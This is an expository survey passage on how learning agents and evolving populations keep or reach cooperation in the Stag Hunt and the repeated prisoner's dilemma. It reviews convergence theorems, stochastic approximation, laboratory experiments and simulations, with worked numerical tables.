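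Under these assumptions, the equilibrium has a neighbourhood U such that, for any η > 0, agents that start in U converge to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − η if c is small enough or m is large enough. Because U does not depend on η, smaller steps are enough to make failure less likely.

So convergence is highly probable but not certain. Shcherbinin and colleagues restate the theorem as convergence with probability 1 from the whole ball on which the drift condition holds, which is stronger than what the original proves. Giannou and colleagues point out that however close the agents start, an unlucky series of estimates can drive them out of the basin, possibly permanently. Their second theorem does prove convergence with probability 1, but only for runs in which the agents never leave the ball. The convergence theorem of Shcherbinin and colleagues likewise assumes, without proving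 it, that the agents remain in the region after they enter it.

The proof follows D, half the squared distance from the equilibrium. Each update changes D by at most the sum of four terms:

- the drift, which is negative inside the ball
- random noise, which averages zero
- systematic error in the estimates
- a term proportional to the square of the step size

Inside the ball, D can therefore rise above its starting value only through accumulated errors. Giannou and colleagues fix a tolerance w for these errors and show that smaller steps make it less likely that the errors ever exceed w. If the agents start with D at most w and the errors stay within the tolerance, D never exceeds 2w + √w. They choose w so that this limit lies inside the ball. (They print the condition with the ball's radius where half its square belongs, but the slip is harmless because a smaller w also works.)

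In the Stag Hunt, the ball contains the points where D is below 1/16, so w can be at most about 0.003. The agents must then start within about 0.08 of mutual Stag.

| Region around mutual Stag | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| Basin under exact policy gradient | 12.5% |
| Ball where the drift condition holds | 9.8% |
| Starts that this proof covers when gradients are noisy | 0.5% |

The last figure depends on the method of proof, and agents who start further out may also stay near the equilibrium. But it shows how much smaller the region covered by a proof can become when the gradients are noisy.

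Another advantage of strict equilibria is that the pull toward them doesn't weaken as the learner approaches, as it does near most kinds of stable point. The last bit of probability on the wrong action lowers the payoff by as much per unit as the first. Giannou and colleagues use this to show that a modified rule reaches a strict equilibrium exactly, after finitely many episodes, again with probability at least 1 − η. Under this rule, each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps and cuts it to a valid probability only when it plays. If the total has reached 1.8, a bad estimate that lowers it by 0.5 leaves it at 1.3, and the agent still always hunts Stag. Under the ordinary rule, the total would already have been cut to 1, and the same estimate would lower it to 0.5.

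### Q-learners in a repeated game

For Q-learners, retention means that the ranking of the estimates never changes.

Take one-period Grim Trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs and γ = 0.6. If both agents follow it, the correct estimates are:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7.5 | 7 |
| Anything else | 4 | 5 |

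The smallest gap between the better and the worse action is 0.5. It plays the same role as a lone deviator's loss in the Stag Hunt.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learners that remember a fixed number of rounds can, with high probability, keep the greedy policy of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium for ever if they start near it. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply by a clear margin after every history the agents can remember. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. For every η > 0, the probability of keeping this policy is at least 1 − η if the agents' estimates start close enough to the equilibrium's. According to the paper, earlier convergence results for several Q-learners either covered agents without memory or had the agents coordinate when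 they explored.

The theorem requires learning to slow down. The nth time an agent tries an action in a given situation, the step size is c/n, where c is a small constant. In the proof, agents also explore less over time, each with probability c/t in round t.

In the proof, every estimate starts within a quarter of the smallest gap of its correct value, a distance of 0.125 for Grim Trigger. The proof then shows that no estimate moves more than half the gap from its correct value. The main threat is the other agent's exploration. If both agents have been cooperating and one explores by defecting, the other gets 1 and then faces mutual defection, for a total value of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 instead of 7.5. With a step size of 0.2, this lowers the cooperating agent's estimate for cooperation to 6.8, below the value of defecting, but with a step size of 0.01 the estimate falls only to 7.465.

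Explorations are therefore harmless if they come late and far apart. The proof bounds the probability that one comes during the first L visits to a situation, or that two come within L visits of each other. For Grim Trigger in this game, L = 100 is enough. The proof's conditions then guarantee retention with 95% probability only if c is below about 0.00005. At that value, the chance that either agent explores at all in the first million rounds is about 1 in 700. The conditions thus secure retention by making exploration extremely rare, though they are probably much stricter than necessary.

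Two agents that never give up one-period Grim Trigger as their greedy policy still defect with probability 1 in the long run. Their exploration probabilities c/t add up to infinity, so if they are cooperating, one of them will eventually explore by defecting. Both then defect until they happen to explore in the same round. The probabilities of that are proportional to 1/t² and have a finite sum, so it happens only finitely many times. With c = 0.01, the breakdown takes extremely long, because the pair's expected number of explorations reaches one only after more than 10²¹ rounds.

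Askenazi-Golan and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-learner's table can converge without its actual payoffs doing so. Their theorem also guarantees payoffs close to the equilibrium's, but these are discounted from the start of learning, so rewards in the distant future barely affect them. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this problem where it is a strict equilibrium, because two agents who follow it soon return to cooperation after a stray defection.

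### Replicator dynamics and imperfect observation

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a family of rules called q-replicator dynamics. Each rule multiplies an action's advantage by the action's current probability raised to a power. A power of 0 gives policy gradient, 1 gives a version of the replicator dynamics, and 2 gives log-barrier dynamics. If an agent hunts Stag with probability 0.9 and its partner always hunts Stag, the agent's probability of hunting Stag rises at rate 0.5 with power 0, 0.09 with power 1 and 0.01 with power 2. The drift condition holds near a strict equilibrium for every power, so learners that start nearby stay there under all these rules with probability at least 1 − η, given suitably small and shrinking steps. The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

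If both agents in a repeated game always cooperate, their rewards don't depend on how they would respond to a defection. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a set of strategy profiles that all produce the same play but may differ in those responses. It also treats an agent's strategy as a probability distribution over complete plans. With two actions and one round of memory, there are 32 such plans, counting the opening move. Most learning agents instead adjust a separate probability for each situation, a case Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave to later work.

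The results extend to some games in which agents see each other's actions imperfectly. In one example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and each sometimes receives a false signal that its partner defected. Both follow win-stay, lose-shift. For a range of small error rates, this is strictly the best strategy for each agent among those that remember one round, so learners near it tend to stay. It is an equilibrium only among the strategies that the agents can represent, because an agent with a longer memory could do better. If such an agent saw a defection in the first round, it would know that its partner had meant to cooperate and that the signal must be wrong.

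### Almost any payoff can last

The folk theorem of game theory is, roughly, that when the players in a repeated game are patient, every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs is the result of some equilibrium. A combination is feasible if the players can achieve it on average by some mixture of outcomes. It is individually rational if every player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hold its payoff down.

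Askenazi-Golan and colleagues adapt a version of the folk theorem by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian for players with limited memory. If the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them strictly more than this secure level can be approximated as closely as we like by a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players follow a path with the desired average payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it. Making each punishment one round longer makes the equilibrium strict but requires slightly more memory. The secure level assumes that opponents punish without randomising, because a player willing to randomise must be indifferent between actions, so the equilibrium wouldn't be strict.

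With Skyrms's payoffs, a player can secure 2 per round by always defecting. The theorem covers steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, but also an arrangement that gives each player 2.1, barely more than mutual defection, and one that gives one player 3.4 and the other 2.1. Each of these has its own equilibrium, and Q-learners that start close enough to that equilibrium's Q-table will probably keep its greedy policy.

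We cannot infer from this breadth which outcome learners will select. The theorem assumes that the agents start near a given equilibrium, so it would still hold if nearly all other starting points led to defection. It also does not compare the neighbourhoods of different equilibria. In the Grim Trigger example, Always Defect has a smallest gap of 1, so the proof gives it a neighbourhood twice as wide in every direction as Grim Trigger's.

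These neighbourhoods are also tiny. With one round of memory and an opening move, the two agents store 20 estimates between them. In the Grim Trigger example, every possible total reward lies between 2.5 and 10, and each estimate must start in an interval of width 0.25. If the starting estimates are drawn independently and uniformly from the possible range, the chance that all 20 fall in their intervals is about 3 in 10³⁰. The true basin may be vastly larger, but the theorem doesn't show whether it is.

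Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that learners can keep a collusive outcome, but not that they tend to find one, and they leave the size and shape of the basins to future research. They nonetheless conclude that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" these basins, and that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Lock-in probability

The retention theorems above assume that the agents are already near the equilibrium at the first update. Agents that start elsewhere may enter its basin after thousands of updates, when their steps are already small. Stochastic approximation theory covers this case. It studies processes that repeatedly take a small step in a direction estimated with noise, which include most learning rules.

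Vivek Borkar and others have studied the lock-in probability. *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (2010) defines it as the probability that a process converges to a particular attractor, given that it enters the attractor's basin. For a process that is currently near a stable equilibrium, *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev’s Formula* (2015) estimates the time needed to reach a small ball around the equilibrium and the probability that the process stays in the ball from then on.

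The lock-in probability depends on where the agents are when they enter and on how large their remaining steps are. For example, suppose the step size at step n is 1/n, the noise in each estimate has variance 1, and the agents remain in the basin as long as the accumulated noise never exceeds some margin. The noise from step n onward has a total variance of 1/n² + 1/(n + 1)² + ..., which is about 1/n. By Kolmogorov's inequality, the probability of ever exceeding the margin is at most this total variance divided by the margin squared.

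| Step at which the agents enter | Failure probability at most, margin 0.2 | Failure probability at most, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 1% |

Entering ten times later divides the bound by ten, and entering with half the margin multiplies it by four. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) proves for a broad class of processes that the probability of converging to an attractor rises towards 1 the later the process is observed in a suitable neighbourhood of it.

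In a repeated game, errors in successive rounds aren't independent, because the outcome of one round determines the situation in the next. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise under verifiable conditions* (2016) derives a lower bound on the lock-in probability for this kind of noise if the process enters the basin of attraction late enough.

Small steps keep agents near whatever outcome they have reached, including a bad one, so a schedule that makes retention almost certain also makes it hard to leave the wrong basin. As a compromise for training with a fixed number of episodes, Giannou and colleagues suggest keeping the step size constant for a large part of training, then shrinking it in proportion to 1/n so that the agents settle down. This is a heuristic, and it doesn't control which basin the agents are in when the steps begin to shrink.

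### What can still break retention

**Constant step sizes.** Many practical learners never reduce their step size. Giannou and colleagues prove convergence with a constant step size only for agents that know their gradients exactly. When the gradient estimates are noisy, the bound on the remaining noise fails because the squares of constant steps add up to infinity. Two agents in the Stag Hunt still stay at cooperation if both come to hunt Stag with probability exactly 1 and never explore, because they never hunt Hare and so never get a misleading estimate. If their behaviour stays even slightly random, there is always a risk that a run of misleading estimates will push them away from cooperation.

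**Lasting exploration.** Several explorations in quick succession can move agents out of an equilibrium, and if the agents explore at a constant rate, such a run will eventually occur. Exploration can also remove the reason to cooperate. If an agent intends to hunt Stag but picks Hare with probability ε, its partner does better with Stag only if ε is below 25%. If Hare pays 3.9, ε must be below 2.5%. An exploration rate of 5% therefore leaves Stag the better choice in the first game but makes Hare better in the second, even when both agents intend to hunt Stag every time.

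**New agents.** Retention theorems assume that the same agents keep learning together. Suppose a newcomer that hunts Stag with probability 0.5 replaces one of two agents that always hunt Stag. The probabilities now add up to 3/2, so the pair is on the policy-gradient separatrix. If the newcomer's probability starts any lower, both agents end up hunting Hare. A newcomer may also use a strategy that the original agents never encountered, and the equilibrium may not be strict against it.

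A change in payoffs can move the separatrix past agents whose policies haven't changed. Two agents that each hunt Stag with probability 0.95 are well inside the Stag basin when the payoff for Hare is 3, because their probabilities add up to 1.9 and the separatrix is where the sum is 1.5. If the payoff for Hare rises to 3.9, the separatrix moves to 1.95, and policy gradient leads the same two agents to Hare.

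## When a population of strategies ends in cooperation

A newcomer with an unfamiliar strategy can break up cooperation between two learners, and a large population always has newcomers. Most of the results below assume that players meet in pairs and that each strategy's share of the population follows the replicator dynamics.

### Grim Trigger against Always Defect

Suppose that only two strategies are present. Some players use the classical, never-forgiving version of Grim Trigger, which Skyrms calls Trigger, and the rest always defect. With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a whole repeated game is worth:

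| | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger against Grim Trigger | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always Defect against Grim Trigger | 6.5 | 14 |
| Grim Trigger against Always Defect | 1.5 | 9 |
| Always Defect against Always Defect | 2.5 | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, Grim Trigger earns 16 more than Always Defect against a Grim Trigger player and 1 less against a defector. If Grim Trigger's share of the population is x, it earns more on average when 16x > 1 − x, so it takes over from any share above 1/17, or 5.9%. With γ = 0.6, the gain and the loss are both 1, and the threshold rises to 50%.

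For other payoffs, the loss from cooperating with a defector is L = P − S, because it lasts only one round. The gain from cooperating with a cooperator is

G = (R − P)γ/(1 − γ) − (T − R),

which is the value of all the later cooperation minus the one-off temptation. The threshold is L/(L + G), provided that G is positive. As players become more patient, G grows without limit and L stays the same, so the threshold falls towards zero. At γ = 0.99 it is already down to 0.5%. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, credit Roger Myerson with the proof that the basin of Always Defect collapses in this way. A population with no cooperators at all still stays where it is, however, because the replicator dynamics cannot create a strategy that nobody uses.

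### How well the threshold predicts what people do

The threshold still matters to people in a laboratory, even though they don't follow the replicator dynamics. As in the Stag Hunt, cooperation is the better reply only when the probability that a partner cooperates is above the threshold.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with changing partners. After every round a computer continued the game with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the session. Defecting against a cooperator paid 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12, while mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48. The formula above gives these thresholds for the six games:

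| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Continues with probability 1/2 | Continues with probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | cooperation is not an equilibrium | 81% |
| 40 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 38% | 16% |

Cooperation declined to low levels as the students gained experience in games where it was not an equilibrium, and it sometimes stayed low even where it was one. In the three games with a threshold below 50%, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, it rose on average, but in several sessions it fell and ended far from full cooperation. Cooperation reached high levels only when both the payoff for cooperation and the chance of continuing were high enough.

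*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools a larger body of evidence, 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 papers. It fits a statistical model of how often people cooperate in the first round of a game. The table gives the model's estimates for payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, next to the Grim Trigger threshold for each case.

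| Chance of another round | Threshold | Cooperation in a person's 1st game | Cooperation in the 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | cooperation is not an equilibrium | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 5.9% | 62% | 81% |

In all three cases, roughly half the players or slightly more cooperate at first. Cooperation then collapses where it cannot be an equilibrium, hardly changes where the starting share is close to the threshold, and grows where the starting share is far above it. The replicator dynamics predict the same directions, but they also predict that everyone eventually cooperates in the last case. After 15 games, about a fifth of the players in that case still did not cooperate. The estimates for the 15th game include only 1,030 of the 2,415 players. The effect of experience also explains why the first experiments, in which each person played only one repeated game,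 found that a higher chance of the game continuing made little difference.

The threshold depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, whereas the condition for Grim Trigger to be an equilibrium does not. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) report that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo varied S in an experiment and found that cooperation changed with it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the size of Always Defect's basin also accounts for an important part of the differences in initial cooperation when players know which round will be the last.

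### Strategies that hold out against any invaders

So far the population has contained only two strategies, but players in a repeated game have infinitely many to choose from. A strategy that does well against Always Defect may do badly against another strategy. Dal Bó and Pujals therefore ask which strategies have a basin of attraction of at least some minimum size, whatever other strategies are in the population.

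In this model, each player sometimes takes the opposite of the action it intended. These mistakes are rare and independent, and both players see the actions taken but not the ones intended. A strategy has a uniformly large basin if there is a share K above zero such that all the other strategies shrink and eventually vanish whenever they together make up no more than K of the population. The same K must work for every finite set of other strategies, and for all players who are patient enough and make few enough mistakes.

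Always Defect fails this test, since a tiny share of Grim Trigger is enough to displace it when players are patient. Grim Trigger also fails, because it cannot recover from mistakes. A strategy we can call Second Chance plays like Grim Trigger, except that if exactly one player defects in the first round, it starts afresh in the second. After such a mistake, two Grim Trigger players defect for ever, while two Second Chance players go back to cooperating. If a Second Chance player is facing Grim Trigger when this happens, it cooperates in the second round, meets defection, and defects from then on.

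From the second round on, this contest matches the earlier one, with Second Chance in the role of Grim Trigger and Grim Trigger in the role of Always Defect. The threshold is therefore the same if we ignore further mistakes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Second Chance displaces Grim Trigger from any starting share above 5.9% at γ = 0.9 and above 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The rarity of the mistake slows the takeover but doesn't change the threshold, because it scales down the gain and the loss equally.

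Dal Bó and Pujals use this construction to prove that no unforgiving strategy has a uniformly large basin. A strategy is unforgiving if it defects for ever after some history, however unlikely that history is.

A stronger result has been proved for symmetric strategies, whose response depends on what happened but not on who did it. Grim Trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are symmetric, while tit-for-tat is not. A symmetric strategy with a uniformly large basin must return to full cooperation with itself after every history, in the limit of very patient players and very rare mistakes. Suppose instead that after some history two of its users earned less than R on average. An invader could cooperate at that point as a signal and go on cooperating with anyone who did the same. To repel the invader, the original strategy must make the average payoff after an unanswered signal lower than before by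 at least some minimum amount. The invader copies the original strategy from then on, so two users of the original strategy would also earn this lower payoff after that history. The same argument then applies to the new history, and each repetition finds a history with a still lower payoff. Since no average payoff can be below S, this is a contradiction.

For asymmetric strategies there is only a partial result. If, after any history, two users of a strategy spend at most a fraction c of their time with one exploiting the other, they must earn at least R − c(T − S) on average from the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this lower bound is 2.5 when c is 10%, but only 1, the payoff for mutual defection, when c is 40%. Dal Bó and Pujals leave open whether an inefficient asymmetric strategy can have a uniformly large basin.

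Win-stay, lose-shift has a uniformly large basin if 2R > T + P. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 just miss this condition, because a deviator loses exactly the 2 points it gained in one round of mutual defection. A trigger strategy can instead punish any deviation with n rounds of defection and then cooperate again. In every prisoner's dilemma, some n is large enough to give this strategy a uniformly large basin. With the payoffs above, two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain from a deviation once the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

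To prove that a strategy passes, Dal Bó and Pujals have to deal with every possible mixture of invaders. Testing them one at a time is not enough, as an example with made-up payoffs shows:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2.99 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C | 2.99 | 3 | 0.9 |

Starting from any mixture of only A and B, A drives out B. The same is true of A and C. But B and C do well against each other, so if each has a share of just over 0.5%, both earn more than A and spread together. In the 2013 version of their paper, Dal Bó and Pujals prove that such combinations can succeed from arbitrarily small shares. They also prove that under the replicator dynamics it is enough to check invaders two at a time, because an invader's advantage depends on who meets whom and every meeting involves only two strategies.

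A "uniformly large" basin can still be small, because K only has to be above zero, and the method of proof never certifies a K above one half. The theorem also requires mistakes to be very rare. The 2013 version allows a mistake rate of roughly (1 − γ)²/2 times a constant that depends on the payoffs. If that constant were 1 and γ were 0.99, fewer than one move in 20,000 could be a mistake. The theorem is about keeping cooperation, not reaching it. Dal Bó and Pujals note that experiments have found little sign of people using win-stay, lose-shift, and they suggest testing it in groups where it is already common.

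### Neutral drift

The mistakes in this model also give different payoffs to strategies that would otherwise earn the same. Without mistakes, no one in a population of Grim Trigger players defects, so a player who cooperates unconditionally earns exactly as much as everyone else. Selection then doesn't act against such players, and in a finite population their share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

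If drift makes unconditional cooperators too common, defectors can invade. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each cooperator earns 30 per repeated game. A rare defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a Grim Trigger player. It therefore does better than the cooperators once more than 44% of the population cooperates unconditionally. Defectors then spread at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Grim Trigger may recover if enough of its players remain, but if drift has removed them all, defection takes over.

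Whether cooperation counts as stable depends on the definition of stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of any one mutant earns strictly less than the strategy's own users. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this standard, because there is always a mutant that behaves differently only in situations that never arise. A strategy is neutrally stable if no single mutant earns more than its users, and many strategies meet this weaker standard. But van Veelen (2007) points out in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* that even when a strategy is neutrally stable, a mutant with no advantage of its own can still create an advantage for another mutant.

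*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, then whatever equilibrium a population is playing, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

| Result | Do players make mistakes? | What the strategy must withstand | Does any strategy succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | no | any one mutant, which must earn strictly less | no |
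| van Veelen | no | any one mutant, which must not earn more | yes, many |
| García and van Veelen | no | a neutral mutant that drifts in, followed by a second mutant | no, if the game is likely enough to continue |
| Dal Bó and Pujals | yes, rarely | any finite mixture of mutants with a total share of at most K | yes, but no unforgiving strategy |

The last two results are consistent because they are about different situations. Suppose everyone uses the trigger strategy with two rounds of punishment, and a few unconditional cooperators appear. After the first mistake, an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating when the trigger strategy would defect. Its partner treats this as another deviation and keeps punishing it. With γ = 0.99 and one mistake in 20,000 moves, the unconditional cooperator earns about 1% less than the others. Unconditional cooperators are therefore no longer neutral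 mutants, and in an infinite population their share falls.

This small disadvantage gives only weak protection. In a small population, chance can outweigh it and raise the share of unconditional cooperators above K, where the theorem of Dal Bó and Pujals no longer applies. The replicator dynamics leave out this possibility because they describe a population so large that chance averages out.

Drift can also help a population enter cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among players who always defect, it also always defects and is neutral. A third strategy cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner. With γ = 0.9, it earns 27 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 8.1 against Always Defect, while the residents earn 10 against each other. It can therefore spread once suspicious tit-for-tat has drifted above about 10% of the population.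 García and van Veelen's theorem covers paths out of every equilibrium, so it makes mutual defection as vulnerable as cooperation, but it doesn't establish where a population spends most of its time.

### Two norms against drift

Another way to stop drift is to treat unconditional cooperators differently even when nobody makes a mistake. This requires players to know how others would behave in situations that have not come up. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game where players have this knowledge because each strategy is a short text that everybody can read. The dictator either splits an endowment of 60 equally with the other player or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' texts and works out which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the amount received, so a dictator who shares loses about a fifth of what the recipient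 gains.

Glass compared nine strategies, two of which treat unconditional cooperators in opposite ways. Cooperation coalition takes everything from defectors and from anyone who would share with a defector. Unconditional cooperators then earn less than conditional ones, so their numbers cannot drift upwards. Chivalry protects unconditional cooperators by treating each player as that player would treat one, so it exploits anyone who would exploit them. Exploitation is then profitable only if there are more than about five unconditional cooperators for each player using Chivalry.

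The two norms cannot live together. The coalition takes from unconditional cooperators, and Chivalry punishes it for doing so. Glass drew 2,000 random starting populations and found two basins:

| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starts | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Main strategies at the end | Cooperation coalition and two kinds of conditional cooperator, a third each | Chivalry (19%), a reciprocator (30%), and three others at 17% each |
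| Unconditional cooperators | almost extinct | 17% |

Defectors almost disappear under both forms of cooperation, so the starting point decides which form the population reaches. The initial shares of the two norms alone predict the outcome for 91% of starts. For the population to reach chivalry, chivalry's initial share has to exceed roughly 1.3 times the coalition's share plus 10 percentage points.

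These percentages depend on the nine strategies and on the learning rule. At each step, Glass makes a strategy's share proportional to e raised to 20 times its average payoff, which differs from the replicator dynamics. In an evenly mixed population, the coalition earns 6.56 and Chivalry 6.41, and this small difference makes the coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step. A slower rule might give Chivalry more time to retaliate. The rule also gives equal shares to strategies with equal payoffs, so the simulation contains no drift. The claim that the coalition stops drift therefore rests on comparing payoffs.

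### Partners who can start again

Defectors are harder to punish when they can leave and start again with a clean record. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population in which each player follows a fixed sequence of m actions, then repeats the last one forever. Two partners continue as long as their actions match. When their actions differ, both return to the start of their sequences.

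Stable cooperation in this game has to begin with a period of mutual defection, which Russell and colleagues call the hazing period. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who defect once and then cooperate each earn 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on. A player who defects in every second round restarts the game each time and earns 1, 5, 1, 5, which also averages 3. Because earlier rounds count for more, one round of hazing cannot deter even a very patient player. With two rounds of hazing, the exploiter earns 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, an average of only 2.33. The hazing period deters defection as punishment does in a trigger strategy, and one round is too short for the same reason that win-stay, lose-shift fails with these payoffs.

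For very patient players, any sequence that starts with two defections and ends in cooperation is stable. Among sequences of seven actions, 16 fit this pattern, and pure defection is also stable.

Russell and colleagues prove that the basin of pure defection shrinks to zero as sequences get longer and players become more patient. Their proof compares pure defection with the sequence closest to it, which defects until the last action and then cooperates forever. The ratio of these two strategies' shares does not depend on any other strategy. If γ = 0.99 and starting populations are uniformly distributed, pure defection wins from 34% of them when m = 3, and from at most 9.4% when m = 7.

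However, the population does not usually reach the best form of cooperation. Russell and colleagues sampled 100,000 starting populations with m = 7 and found that the largest basins belong to sequences with long hazing periods. The best sequence cooperates after the shortest possible hazing, and its basin shrinks as sequences get longer. In a random starting population, many players defect in any given round, and they exploit anyone who starts cooperating early. Long hazing lowers payoffs more when players are less patient. With γ = 0.99, two players who defect for six rounds before cooperating average 2.88 per round, compared with 2.96 for the best sequence. With γ = 0.9, the averages are 2.06 and 2.62.

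The result about pure defection also requires that an interaction continue as long as the actions match. If it can still restart by chance with probability ε, the upper bound on the basin of pure defection no longer falls to zero. With ε = 10%, the bound levels off at 5.9%, however long the sequences are and however patient the players are. This equals the Grim Trigger threshold for γ = 0.9, because the chance of an early end works like discounting. If ε is 50% or more, no cooperative sequence is stable with these payoffs.

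### Learners with unequal learning rates

In all these models, players switch between ready-made strategies. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) instead models a population in which each agent improves its own strategy by policy gradient. A strategy consists of two probabilities: reciprocity, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. Every agent plays against all 2,500 agents, and then they all take a gradient step at once.

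Let r be the amount by which a partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness. An agent that cooperates one more time gains r on average from the partner's response and loses 0.5, so it benefits only if r is above 0.5. Wolfe and Plotkin start with random strategies, for which r averages zero. Every agent therefore begins to cooperate less, and forgiveness falls to its minimum throughout the population.

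When all agents have the same learning rate, reciprocity falls as well, and the population ends at Always Defect. When the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, some slow learners start with high reciprocity and still have most of it after the others have turned to defection. They lose little more after that, because their partners rarely cooperate, so how they respond to cooperation hardly affects their payoff. These slow learners make it worthwhile for others to reciprocate, and the population moves to generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

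To check this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. They found that the distribution of reciprocity at that point had already determined the outcome. A population that had learned at unequal rates still reached cooperation when all agents then received the same low rate, and a population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when the rates then became unequal.

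Wolfe and Plotkin have proved only part of this. One theorem gives a condition on the distribution of reciprocity that guarantees convergence to Always Defect, and another that guarantees convergence to tit-for-tat if forgiveness is held at its minimum. Many populations meet neither condition. If every agent uses either tit-for-tat or Always Defect, the condition for tit-for-tat requires just over a third of them to use it, while a single tit-for-tat agent among 2,500 is enough to violate the condition for defection. Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness collapsed, though the equal-rate population later met the condition for defection. The route from random strategies to generous tit-for-tat has been shown only in simulation.

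Retention of cooperation is unusual here too. Generous tit-for-tat is a fixed point but not an attractor, since a small disturbance can push the agents away from it. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed the population in 500 simulations with unequal learning rates and 500 with equal rates. All agents returned to full reciprocity, after a detour, in every simulation with unequal rates, but none did in any simulation with equal rates.

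Random noise can also rescue cooperation, as unequal learning rates can. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each gradient step, a population with equal learning rates ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, although two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection.

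## How random exploration leads into cooperation and out of it

The noise that rescued cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's population never stopped. If agents can make any mistake at any time, and never stop making them, they eventually enter and leave every basin. The useful questions are then how much time they spend in each basin and how long they take to move between basins.

### Counting mistakes

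In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*) and Young (*The Evolution of Conventions*) showed how to answer the first question by counting mistakes. Suppose 100 players play Skyrms's Stag Hunt. In each period, a player hunts Stag if more than 75 of the 100 did in the last period, and Hare otherwise. With a small probability ε, the player makes a mistake and does the opposite.

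If everyone intends to hunt Stag, 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make everyone intend to hunt Hare in the next period. Moving from Hare to Stag takes 76. The probability of k simultaneous mistakes shrinks roughly like ε^k, where ε is the rate of mistakes, so as ε falls, moves from Hare to Stag become rare much faster than moves from Stag to Hare. In the limit, the population spends practically all its time at Hare. Hare is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one we still observe in the long run when the rate of mistakes becomes very small.

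In a population game with two actions and two strict equilibria, it takes more mistakes to leave the equilibrium with the larger basin, so this method usually selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which can be cooperation. When Grim Trigger competed with Always Defect at γ = 0.9, Grim Trigger took over whenever its initial share was above 5.9%. With 100 players, it therefore takes 6 mistakes to leave Always Defect and 95 to leave Grim Trigger.

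When there are more than two equilibria, the population may pass through one on its way to another. Young's method accounts for this with trees. A tree for an equilibrium is a set of arrows that leads to it from all the others, and each arrow requires some number of mistakes. The stochastically stable equilibria are those that have a tree with the fewest total mistakes.

### How long the long run takes

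The Stag Hunt example is simple enough that we can calculate the average time before the population switches. With 10 players, leaving Stag takes 3 mistakes and leaving Hare takes 8.

| Players | Mistake rate | Periods before leaving Stag | Periods before leaving Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 1% | 8,800 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 10% | 76,000 | 10⁵⁴ |
| 100 | 1% | 10²⁷ | 10¹²⁹ |

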